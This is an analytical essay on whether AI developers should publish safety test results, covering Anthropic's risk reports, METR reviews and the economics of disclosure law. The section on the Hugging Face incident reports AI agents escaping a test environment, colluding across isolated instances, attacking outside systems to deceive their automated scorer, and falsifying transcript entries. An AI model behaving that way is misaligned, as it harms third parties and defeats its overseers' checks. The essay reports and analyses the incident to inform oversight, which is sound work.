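The public version of the August report was accurate, but it left out how close the company was to a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

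The public version described the speed-up as "not yet" twofold, while the private version put it just under two and allowed that it might be higher. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR examined the private figures and found that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

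Anthropic had a reason to favor an estimate below two, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. When METR later made its own assessment of the company's acceleration, most of the team settled on about twofold but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

The wording mattered because the company's policy depends heavily on this number. A reader who saw "not yet" would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached its own threshold, while one who saw "roughly two, and plausibly more" would have asked what the company planned to do if it already had. The threshold also covers progress that the company expects, so a statement about the present could not settle whether Anthropic had met it. METR published its review of this section on November 5, when the models it judged were nearly four months old.

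Cotra writes that in the same week Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. On November 10, less than three months after the public "not yet", Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

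The February and August reports are also harder to compare because Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between them. A change in the rating may therefore reflect the updated threshold as well as a new model.

Mowshowitz's broader complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* is that the August document concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. This is worth checking for in any risk report. If a company admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, for example, it should be less confident in every conclusion that depends on those tests. METR's October review of the misalignment section could not fully settle such questions, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

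### What a reader needs to check a claim

Most readers cannot question a company's staff as METR did, but they can ask four things about any published result.

- **What is the score compared with?** In the invented biology trial, a model group that gets 60% of the steps right sounds alarming until one learns that people with a search engine got 40%. Useful baselines include earlier models, human experts and people working without AI.
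- **How hard did the testers try?** A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions, few tools or little time. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety.
- **How many people, problems or attempts does the result rest on?** With 20 volunteers in each group, the trial could not distinguish a gap of 4 points from one of 36.
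- **What result would have changed the conclusion?** If the company can't name one, the test was never able to show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's survey came close to this, because its most reassuring option covered everything from no risk to nearly even odds.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a passage METR drafted about how it made a "preliminary assessment" of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied on 212 benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic, along with background knowledge of trends and earlier models. It also ran "a small number of evaluations to complement our primary sources of evidence". One asks the model to conduct open-ended research and write a report. Another is a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

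The comparison with earlier models helps a reader judge whether Mythos 5.1 is an unusual leap. It is less useful for judging whether the model can do a researcher's job, for which a reader would want human scores on the same tasks. According to the passage, METR could see the model's written reasoning during its ten days of access. This helps a reader assess the elicitation, but a reader would also want the number of attempts and the computing budget for each. Because the benchmark scores came from Anthropic, readers have to trust the company's own elicitation for most of the evidence.

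The 212 benchmarks may amount to a much smaller sample, because scores on benchmarks that test similar skills tend to rise and fall together. Readers also cannot tell from a list of sources what would have changed the conclusion. They would need a stated score, or at least a description of the behaviour, that would have led METR to a different judgement. The passage is open about its limits and discloses that METR worked under an unpaid agreement, but readers must still take a good deal on trust.

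One result in the August risk report is easier to check. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic tested its models on 449 real problems from its own research. The unreleased Model 2 solved 62.8%, Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview solved 54.8%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

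These figures include a baseline, a sample size and a score that would count as alarming. If the problems behave like a random sample, each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could easily be. A reader would still need to know how Anthropic arrived at 85%. METR's objection from February also applies, since a model can speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone. In the same report, Anthropic privately estimated that research was already going almost twice as fast, though Model 2 was still 22 points short of the mark.

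### Models used only inside companies

The public learns least about models that companies use but do not release. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

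If companies keep more models internal, much of the evidence in this section will disappear. Without a release, nothing would trigger a system card, and under California's law companies send summaries of internal risks to a state office in confidence. Independent researchers could not test the models, and no customers would report what they did. METR needed this kind of evidence to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own report could not support.

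An internal model can matter a great deal without being released. 吕 reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Leaving such models out can also distort estimates of overall AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks adding the newer internal models makes that argument untenable, and doing so raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

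Use inside a company can also involve many people. The classifier gap Anthropic disclosed in August came from a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off a safeguard against dangerous biology on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without the safeguard and generated about 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, which helps explain why the gap lasted almost a year. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse. To judge how reassuring that is, readers would need to know how many of the exchanges the reviewers examined, and how.

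Risk reports are the main public source of information on companies' internal models, but they quickly go out of date. Anthropic's February report does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed when METR finished reviewing it in late April. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards.

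Outside assessments of internal use are rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of the AI agents working inside their companies. METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. It reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The study let the public compare four developers, which no single company's report could do, but its assessment window lasted only four weeks and closed on March 16, months before Anthropic disclosed Model 2.

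## The reasons for making test results public

Advocates of disclosure give at least five reasons why AI companies should publish more of their test results, and each calls for a different kind of publication. For example, if companies owe the public a justification, they have to publish their reasoning in terms people can follow, but if the aim is to catch mistakes, scientists need the data. The reasons also depend on different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

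### What companies owe the people they put at risk

A company that builds a dangerous model puts people at risk without asking them. Once companies have deployed AI widely, nobody can opt out of its effects on society, even by refusing to use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with seat belts, which let people reduce their own risk. A company that imposes such a risk on people arguably owes them the facts about it and a justification for it.

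Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a philosophical version of this argument. He writes about computer systems that governments and companies use to govern people, such as algorithms that inform bail decisions or determine which posts people see. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power is in tension with democratic values even when its holders mean well, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, makes them unequal and takes shared decisions out of their hands.

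Lazar thinks good results do not fully answer that objection. The powerful must also follow proper rules and answer for breaking them, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They need proper authority too, meaning the right to exercise their power, and he assumes that governing power must be democratically authorised. But people can't meaningfully authorise what they know nothing about, or hold anyone to account for breaches they can't detect. Lazar concludes that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the powerful meet both standards, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

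Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret system to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, he has no way to show that he is a constable. Lazar argues that the town failed to give the constables authority because it acted in secret.

The argument holds even if publication makes no one safer. Even if a company is right that its model poses little risk, people can still object that they had no way to tell. Lazar doesn't ask companies to publish every detail or explain every decision. In the invented biology trial, a citizen would need to know who chose the 30-point threshold and why, that the plausible range extended past it, and who approved the release, but the laboratory steps could stay private.

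The argument works only if a developer's decisions about risk are the kind of power that needs democratic authority. Lazar's publicity requirement applies to high-stakes governing, and he defines governing as setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. A platform that polices speech clearly fits that definition. It is less clear that a company governs when it decides a catastrophic risk is low enough to impose, since a chemical plant can endanger its neighbours without governing them. The best reply is probably that governments normally decide how much catastrophic risk a whole society should bear, so a company that makes this decision is doing a government's job. Someone who thinks competence alone gives people the right to decide will not accept this. The reply also doesn't settle how the public should make the choice or consent to it.

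### Letting outsiders find mistakes

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and people in the industry were discussing how outside evaluators could verify such commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this is premature because the companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure that danger. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them.

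They would also practise what Cotra calls evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies learn what their competitors do**, in enough detail to try it themselves.
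- **Outside scientists can help set safety standards.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Cotra therefore expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- **People can evaluate the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company can get away with hiring someone lenient.

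METR, Cotra's employer, would gain from more demand for such investigations, but the norm she proposes would also expose its own mistakes.

Readers catch errors in published material only if they have the right skills and the material contains enough information for them to spot the errors. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not contain enough for its readers to discover the missing survey answer that METR found.

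### What the Hugging Face investigation added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. On August 26 it published a 37-page report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page investigation that OpenAI had requested.

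OpenAI's own account included unflattering details. It disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the worst of the attack. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and noticed that agents were using internal software as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered.

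The independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

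It also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. To prevent similar attacks, a company that believed OpenAI's explanation might just hide its answer keys better, but Wijk and colleagues' findings suggest that agents may try to deceive whatever checks their work.

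The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI stated that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The outside team found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All of these entries were small, obvious tests of the technique. The two statements may refer to different records, but someone who had read only OpenAI's would not have known to question it.

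Some of the independent findings were reassuring. In a shorter summary of the same title (2026), Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI said something similar about human reviewers, but the claim is more convincing from people who had the transcripts and took no payment from the company.

The investigation improved because the outsiders pushed for more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, it invited them back twice and eventually supplied a second set of 1,196, some of which were also in the first. They learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

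The report also disclosed the limits of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigators examined and could redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the team had to paraphrase others. The team could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack, to get through the transcripts, and says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it. Knowing these limits, readers can adjust their confidence in the findings, in line with Cotra's third benefit. Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". This slightly overstates the case, since readers have neither the transcripts nor the instructions the team gave to its analysis agents.

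The public still had to take OpenAI's word on the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its planned fixes, all of which the agreement excluded. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. Hugging Face's report, published in July, was a few pages shorter but included specific code and evidence from its systems.

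The agreement also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and outsiders soon found evidence that it was. On September 4, Reuters reported that researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers to OpenAI agents, which had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks. According to The Next Web, the activity dated to May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. Two researchers had found it by searching the open web, without a tip or access to OpenAI's systems. Outsiders can do this work well, but they succeeded here only because the agents had left traces on a public site.

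### Learning from competitors

The first benefit Cotra lists is that public disclosure helps AI companies learn from each other. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mostly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. She complains that these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be, and the researchers may share this complaint.

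Publishing one company's test results can help other companies improve safety only if they have similar problems, and they often do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on many others. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

The Hugging Face reports contain lessons that a competitor could use immediately. OpenAI found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A competitor could check for impossible tasks before giving its agents days to attempt them.

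This argument supports publishing methods and failures in detail, but it doesn't strictly require the public to see them, because companies could exchange the same information through a confidential programme. Cotra says people have tried this and found it very difficult, which makes publication the practical option for now. The argument also depends on the details helping safety more than they help attackers or commercial rivals, and critics dispute both points.

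### Evidence for legislators

Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned the *California Report* in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report argues that governments need to know what developers do in order to buy AI sensibly and to design and enforce rules. Officials can't tell whether a new rule is necessary if they can't see how companies manage a risk. The report supports this with the history of two industries that kept their own findings about harm from the public.

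Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they paid for statements that emphasised uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". When the United States first regulated cigarettes in 1966, it required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied for that line and opposed stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

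The energy industry also had an early warning. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 a Stanford engineer told an institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk and promoted more fossil fuels.

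Private findings can be valuable as admissions even when they contain no new science. Independent scientists had published the main evidence against smoking by the mid-1950s, so legislators did not need the tobacco companies' files to know that cigarettes were dangerous. But the files would have shown them that the companies did not believe the doubts they were spreading, and the campaign would have been much harder to sustain. Similarly, the private remark in Anthropic's August 2026 report that research might already be going more than twice as fast was informative partly because it came from Anthropic.

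Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Several AI developers have published alarming findings about their own models, which tobacco companies never did voluntarily. The contributors also chose cases where concealment did great damage, so these cases cannot show how often concealment matters. The tobacco history also gives reason to doubt that evidence is enough, because the first federal rules remained weak after the science was public. The contributors accept this and call transparency necessary but insufficient.

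Legislators could also receive the evidence in confidence. The *California Report* accepts that some information should go only to an agency or an auditor, but it often favours publication because journalists, academics and other citizens tend to notice technological harms before governments do.

### Making promises costly to break

Publication can also hold companies to their promises. A company can quietly abandon a private promise to stop at a certain threshold, but if it makes the promise publicly and publishes its results, everyone can see when it breaks its word. Bommasani and colleagues expect that publishing and verifying safety practices would create a "race to the top", because a company that fell behind would attract scrutiny.

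After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI promised in July to publish "a technical report of our learnings for everyone", as other AI executives called for more details (Fortune, 2026). It published the report about a month later. Breaking the promise would have been embarrassing because anyone could have noticed. But OpenAI had not said what the report would contain, so it could leave out the prompt without breaking its promise.

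Disclosure can hold a company to its promises only if the promises are precise, outsiders can observe the company's conduct, and someone can penalise a breach. Safety frameworks often fail the first condition, since a company that promises to avoid "severe" risk without defining it can hardly be shown to have broken its promise. Publicity may even make promises vaguer, because vague promises are safer for companies. Companies can also withdraw promises openly. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so the embarrassment evidently did not deter them. Evidence from other industries can help show how much disclosure changes behaviour in practice.

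### Openness without trust or power

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that greater openness had not made people trust institutions more. Transparency removes secrecy, but it does not stop people from deceiving others, and trust depends on avoiding deception. People who know everything they write will be published may write evasively. O'Neill thought sensible trust requires information people can check and a chance to question whoever provides it.

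Her objection is strong against publishing more documents like the current ones. Anthropic's public "not yet" about the speed of its research was literally accurate but still misleading. Cotra's proposal partly meets the objection because it calls for evidence that readers can check. But the pressure to write cautiously remains. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Legally requiring companies to allow investigations would ease that pressure, since investigators would no longer depend on an invitation.

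Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that it can be disconnected from power, so people may learn about a harm and have no means of stopping it. A reader who learned in August that 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face had no say in what OpenAI did next. OpenAI had stopped all work on the main model involved on July 25, a month before the reports appeared, so the reports can't be credited with that decision.

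This criticism weakens some of the five arguments more than others. Public promises lose most of their force if nobody can punish a breach. Lazar's argument survives because he already requires that people be able to challenge the powerful and ultimately replace them, but publication alone would not satisfy him. Scientists with the data and somewhere to publish can find errors without formal power, but they can't make a company correct them.

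Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there can be no accountability without a critical audience, and for frontier AI that audience is small. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in detail and supplied two of the three Hugging Face investigators, but it depends on the companies' cooperation for access. Publishing the underlying evidence would let other scientists work on the same questions without a company's invitation.

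## How a duty to disclose changes what companies do

Legislators would not need to force companies to publish their test results if companies already had good commercial reasons to do so. Economists have a well-known argument that companies do have such reasons, but AI developers meet few of the conditions it requires. Seeing where the argument fails helps show what a disclosure law has to accomplish. Economic theory also suggests that a company may choose to find out less if it must publish whatever it finds.

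### Why silence should look like bad news

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the argument to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In an example market, product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't see quality, but will pay $1 for every point they expect to get.

If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay $50. A firm with a quality of 80 loses $30 by staying silent, so it publishes its score, as does every other firm above 50. Buyers now know that the silent firms all lie between 0 and 50, and will pay them only $25. That gives every firm above 25 a reason to publish, which pushes the price of a silent firm's product down to $12.50. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst firm is silent.

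If markets worked like this, a disclosure law would impose costs and reveal nothing new. Customers could also safely assume the worst about any AI developer that published no results from its biology tests.

### Where the argument fails

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, several of them strong. One is that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that publishing a score costs $10. A firm with a quality of 20 would sell its product for $20 and keep $10 after paying to publish. It can get the same $10 by staying silent, because the firms below 20 have an average quality of 10. Every firm below 20 therefore stays silent. If publishing cost $30, every firm below 60 would. For an AI developer, publishing takes staff time and risks helping a rival. This silence doesn't by itself justify a disclosure law, though. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result that forcing firms to publish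 is wasteful when cost is their only reason for silence.

A more serious problem arises when some firms haven't tested their products, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half the firms have tested, and buyers can't tell which ones. The untested firms have nothing to publish, but their average quality is 50, so silence is no longer a sure sign of a bad product. A silent firm's product ends up selling for about $41, and every tested firm that scored below 41 hides among the untested ones. (Out of 100 firms, 50 untested firms averaging 50 and about 21 tested firms averaging about 21 stay silent, for an overall average of 41.) *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes such firms as riding "on the coattails" of those that don't know their own risk.

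Readers of AI safety documents are often in the position of these buyers. When a Chinese company releases a model without any safety results, as most of those in the SemiAnalysis review did, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did badly in tests or was never tested. If nine in ten firms in the example had tested, the cut-off would fall from 41 to 24, because buyers would be more suspicious of silence. A rule that made developers list every evaluation they ran, even without the results, would therefore put pressure on them to publish the results too.

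Unravelling also depends on buyers paying more for a better product, and they mostly have no reason to pay more for a lower catastrophic risk. A law firm that uses an AI model to summarise contracts gains almost nothing if the model is worse at helping a stranger make a weapon. It may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. The developer therefore earns little from its customers for a good result on a biology test, and may lose little from a bad one until there is an accident. The market should work better for faults that hurt the customer directly, such as invented legal citations.

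Companies may also stay silent to protect their whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who all avoided discussing long-term harm even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A company that advertised its cigarettes as less harmful would have won customers from its rivals but reminded everyone that smoking was dangerous. An AI developer that published detailed evidence of its model's dangerous abilities, along with proof that its safeguards worked, might bring on regulation of every developer.

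When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders can misread a company's silence even if the facts it withholds are good. *Incomplete Disclosure* examined a voluntary system of hygiene grades for restaurants and found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants displayed theirs to stand out. The paper's preferred explanation is that the best restaurants stayed silent to signal confidence.

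Sellers that do publish also tend to choose the form that suits them. *Test Design* concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market where sellers decide what information to provide. The developer in the invented biology trial would also prefer a pass/fail test.

### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

A law could deal with most of these problems by requiring companies to publish what they know. But companies decide how much they know.

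In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) modelled a seller that can test its product for free. They found that the seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a legal duty, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish to escape suspicion. With a legal duty, a seller can say that it hasn't tested, and buyers will believe it because hiding a result would be illegal.

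Polinsky and Shavell extend the argument to tests that cost money. In the earlier example, when half the firms have tested, a firm that tests and may keep its score private gets the full value of its product if it scores above 41, and $41.40 if it scores lower. That averages $58.60, compared with $41.40 for a firm that doesn't test, so the firm would pay up to about $17 for a test.

Now suppose firms must publish their test results. A firm that tests gets what its product is worth, which averages $50. A firm that doesn't test also gets $50, since buyers know it isn't hiding a result. Because testing no longer raises the firm's expected revenue, the firm won't pay for it.

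In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a duty to disclose makes testing less valuable to a firm, but the firm still gains from testing because knowing its risk lets it set a better price. The firm tends to test too little, however, because its customers get part of the benefit. When demand is linear, the firm's gain from testing under the duty is exactly half of society's gain.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. A duty to disclose exposes bad results that firms would otherwise hide, but firms run more tests when they are free to stay silent. Those extra tests produce more good news, some of which would never have come to light under a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

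If a duty to disclose leads companies to run fewer tests, the loss of some tests may not matter. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers gather too much information when they are allowed to withhold it, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. In the paper's numerical example, every product is sold whether or not anyone tests it, so a test only changes which firms earn more. Society loses nothing if a duty to disclose stops firms from paying for such tests. Tests for dangerous abilities are different, because a developer can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

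The duty is also most likely to deter the companies that most need to test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result assumes sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. If she must show buyers any survey she commissions, she may skip the survey so that she looks like any other seller who hasn't checked. Owners of sound houses, meanwhile, order unnecessary surveys to set themselves apart. AI developers are probably more like this homeowner than like Shavell's sellers, since their staff use a model for weeks before formal tests finish and may well suspect what the tests will show.

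Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a compromise, in which the seller must disclose the results but can wait until after the sale. This discourages investigation less than a duty to disclose before the sale, but more than no duty. An AI law could copy it by letting developers publish the details of a test some months after release, but readers then could not object while the company was still deciding whether to release the model.

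METR raises the same worry about AI in its note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* A developer that expects a bad result to cause headlines, lawsuits or a delay has a reason not to run the test.

### Requiring the test as well

Economists' models mostly deal with harm to customers, but the worst harm from AI could fall on anyone. A hypothetical example shows how this could affect incentives. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new AI model has a serious flaw. If the flaw is not fixed, it will cost the company $12 million and other people $100 million. A thorough test costs $1 million and is certain to find any flaw, which the company can fix for $2 million. If the company has to publish a bad result, it also loses $10 million in business, even after fixing the flaw.

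| What the company does | Its own expected cost | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no test | $2.4 million | $20 million |
| Runs the thorough test and may keep the result private | $1.4 million | None |
| Runs the thorough test and must publish the result | $3.4 million | None |
| Runs a weak test and must publish the result | $2.6 million | $18 million |

If the company may keep the result private, testing is its cheapest choice, so the company finds and fixes any flaw. A duty to publish raises the cost of the thorough test to $3.4 million, and the company then saves $1 million by not testing at all. As a result, the public gets no information and faces $20 million of expected harm.

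If a company must run the test as well as disclose the results, it can't avoid disclosure by not testing. The company pays more, but other people avoid the harm and learn what the test found. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion for product risks. They argue that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out about those risks, it should require firms to disclose what they learn.

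The weak test in the last row shows why they include the word "perfectly". It costs $200,000 and catches only one flaw in ten. A company that has to test and publish the results, but can choose the test, will prefer this one to the thorough test, and the public will usually read that the company found no problem.

Regulators find it hard to specify a good test even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers must test against a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A rule for frontier AI would have to keep up with models that change every few months. Publishing the method along with the score would partly remedy this by letting readers discount a weak test.

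Existing laws tend to regulate either testing or publication well, but seldom both. Drug regulators require clinical trials before a company can sell a new medicine, but that requirement did not by itself make every trial public. The EU's code of practice is stricter about testing than about publication, while California's law is stricter about publication. A developer in California could therefore report less by promising fewer or easier evaluations in its framework, though having to justify the change publicly discourages this somewhat.

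A duty to test also has to apply early enough. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should, at a minimum, test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company. A requirement that applied only at release would let a developer skip these tests for as long as it kept the model internal.

Enforcement can fail too. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has undisclosed information. They think this is reasonable because the state can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Without an express power to inspect developers, California's Office of Emergency Services would depend heavily on whistleblowers or on an investigation by the attorney general.

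Legal liability could give companies another reason to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for all the harm its product does, even when it took proper care, has a reason to learn about the dangers. Its customers no longer need to worry about the risk, so it makes no difference in the model whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Liability helps less with catastrophic AI risk, because a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

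The theory can show the direction of these incentives but not their strength. AI developers have other reasons to test, including the danger a bad model poses to their own systems, and several have published alarming results voluntarily. Experience with older disclosure rules gives a better idea of how companies respond.

### Toxic chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. Each year, factories report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory doesn't limit releases, so it can reduce them only if people react to the figures.

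Investors reacted quickly. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the agency published the first figures. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

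It is hard to say how much of this fall the inventory caused. The inventory covered the whole country at once, which left no similar group of factories without it for comparison, and Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990. Konar and Cohen's comparison is stronger evidence because it looks at which companies changed most, but it still relies on the companies' own reports.

Those reports are not always reliable. The act does not require factories to measure their releases beyond what other laws demand, so many submit estimates. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always come with similar reductions in measured pollution. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported numbers also did not follow the usual pattern for such data, which suggests that some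 factories reported inaccurately.

The inventory had two advantages that AI disclosure lacks. Every factory reported in pounds, so a journalist could rank the worst polluters in a state in an afternoon, and monitors that the companies did not own also measured pollution. Independent researchers can provide a similar check on AI only for models that developers release.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results on a card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, and the main change was that customers could now see the results, so this was close to a pure test of disclosure.

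*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) is the best-known evaluation. Jin and Leslie combined every hygiene inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' quarterly revenue and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

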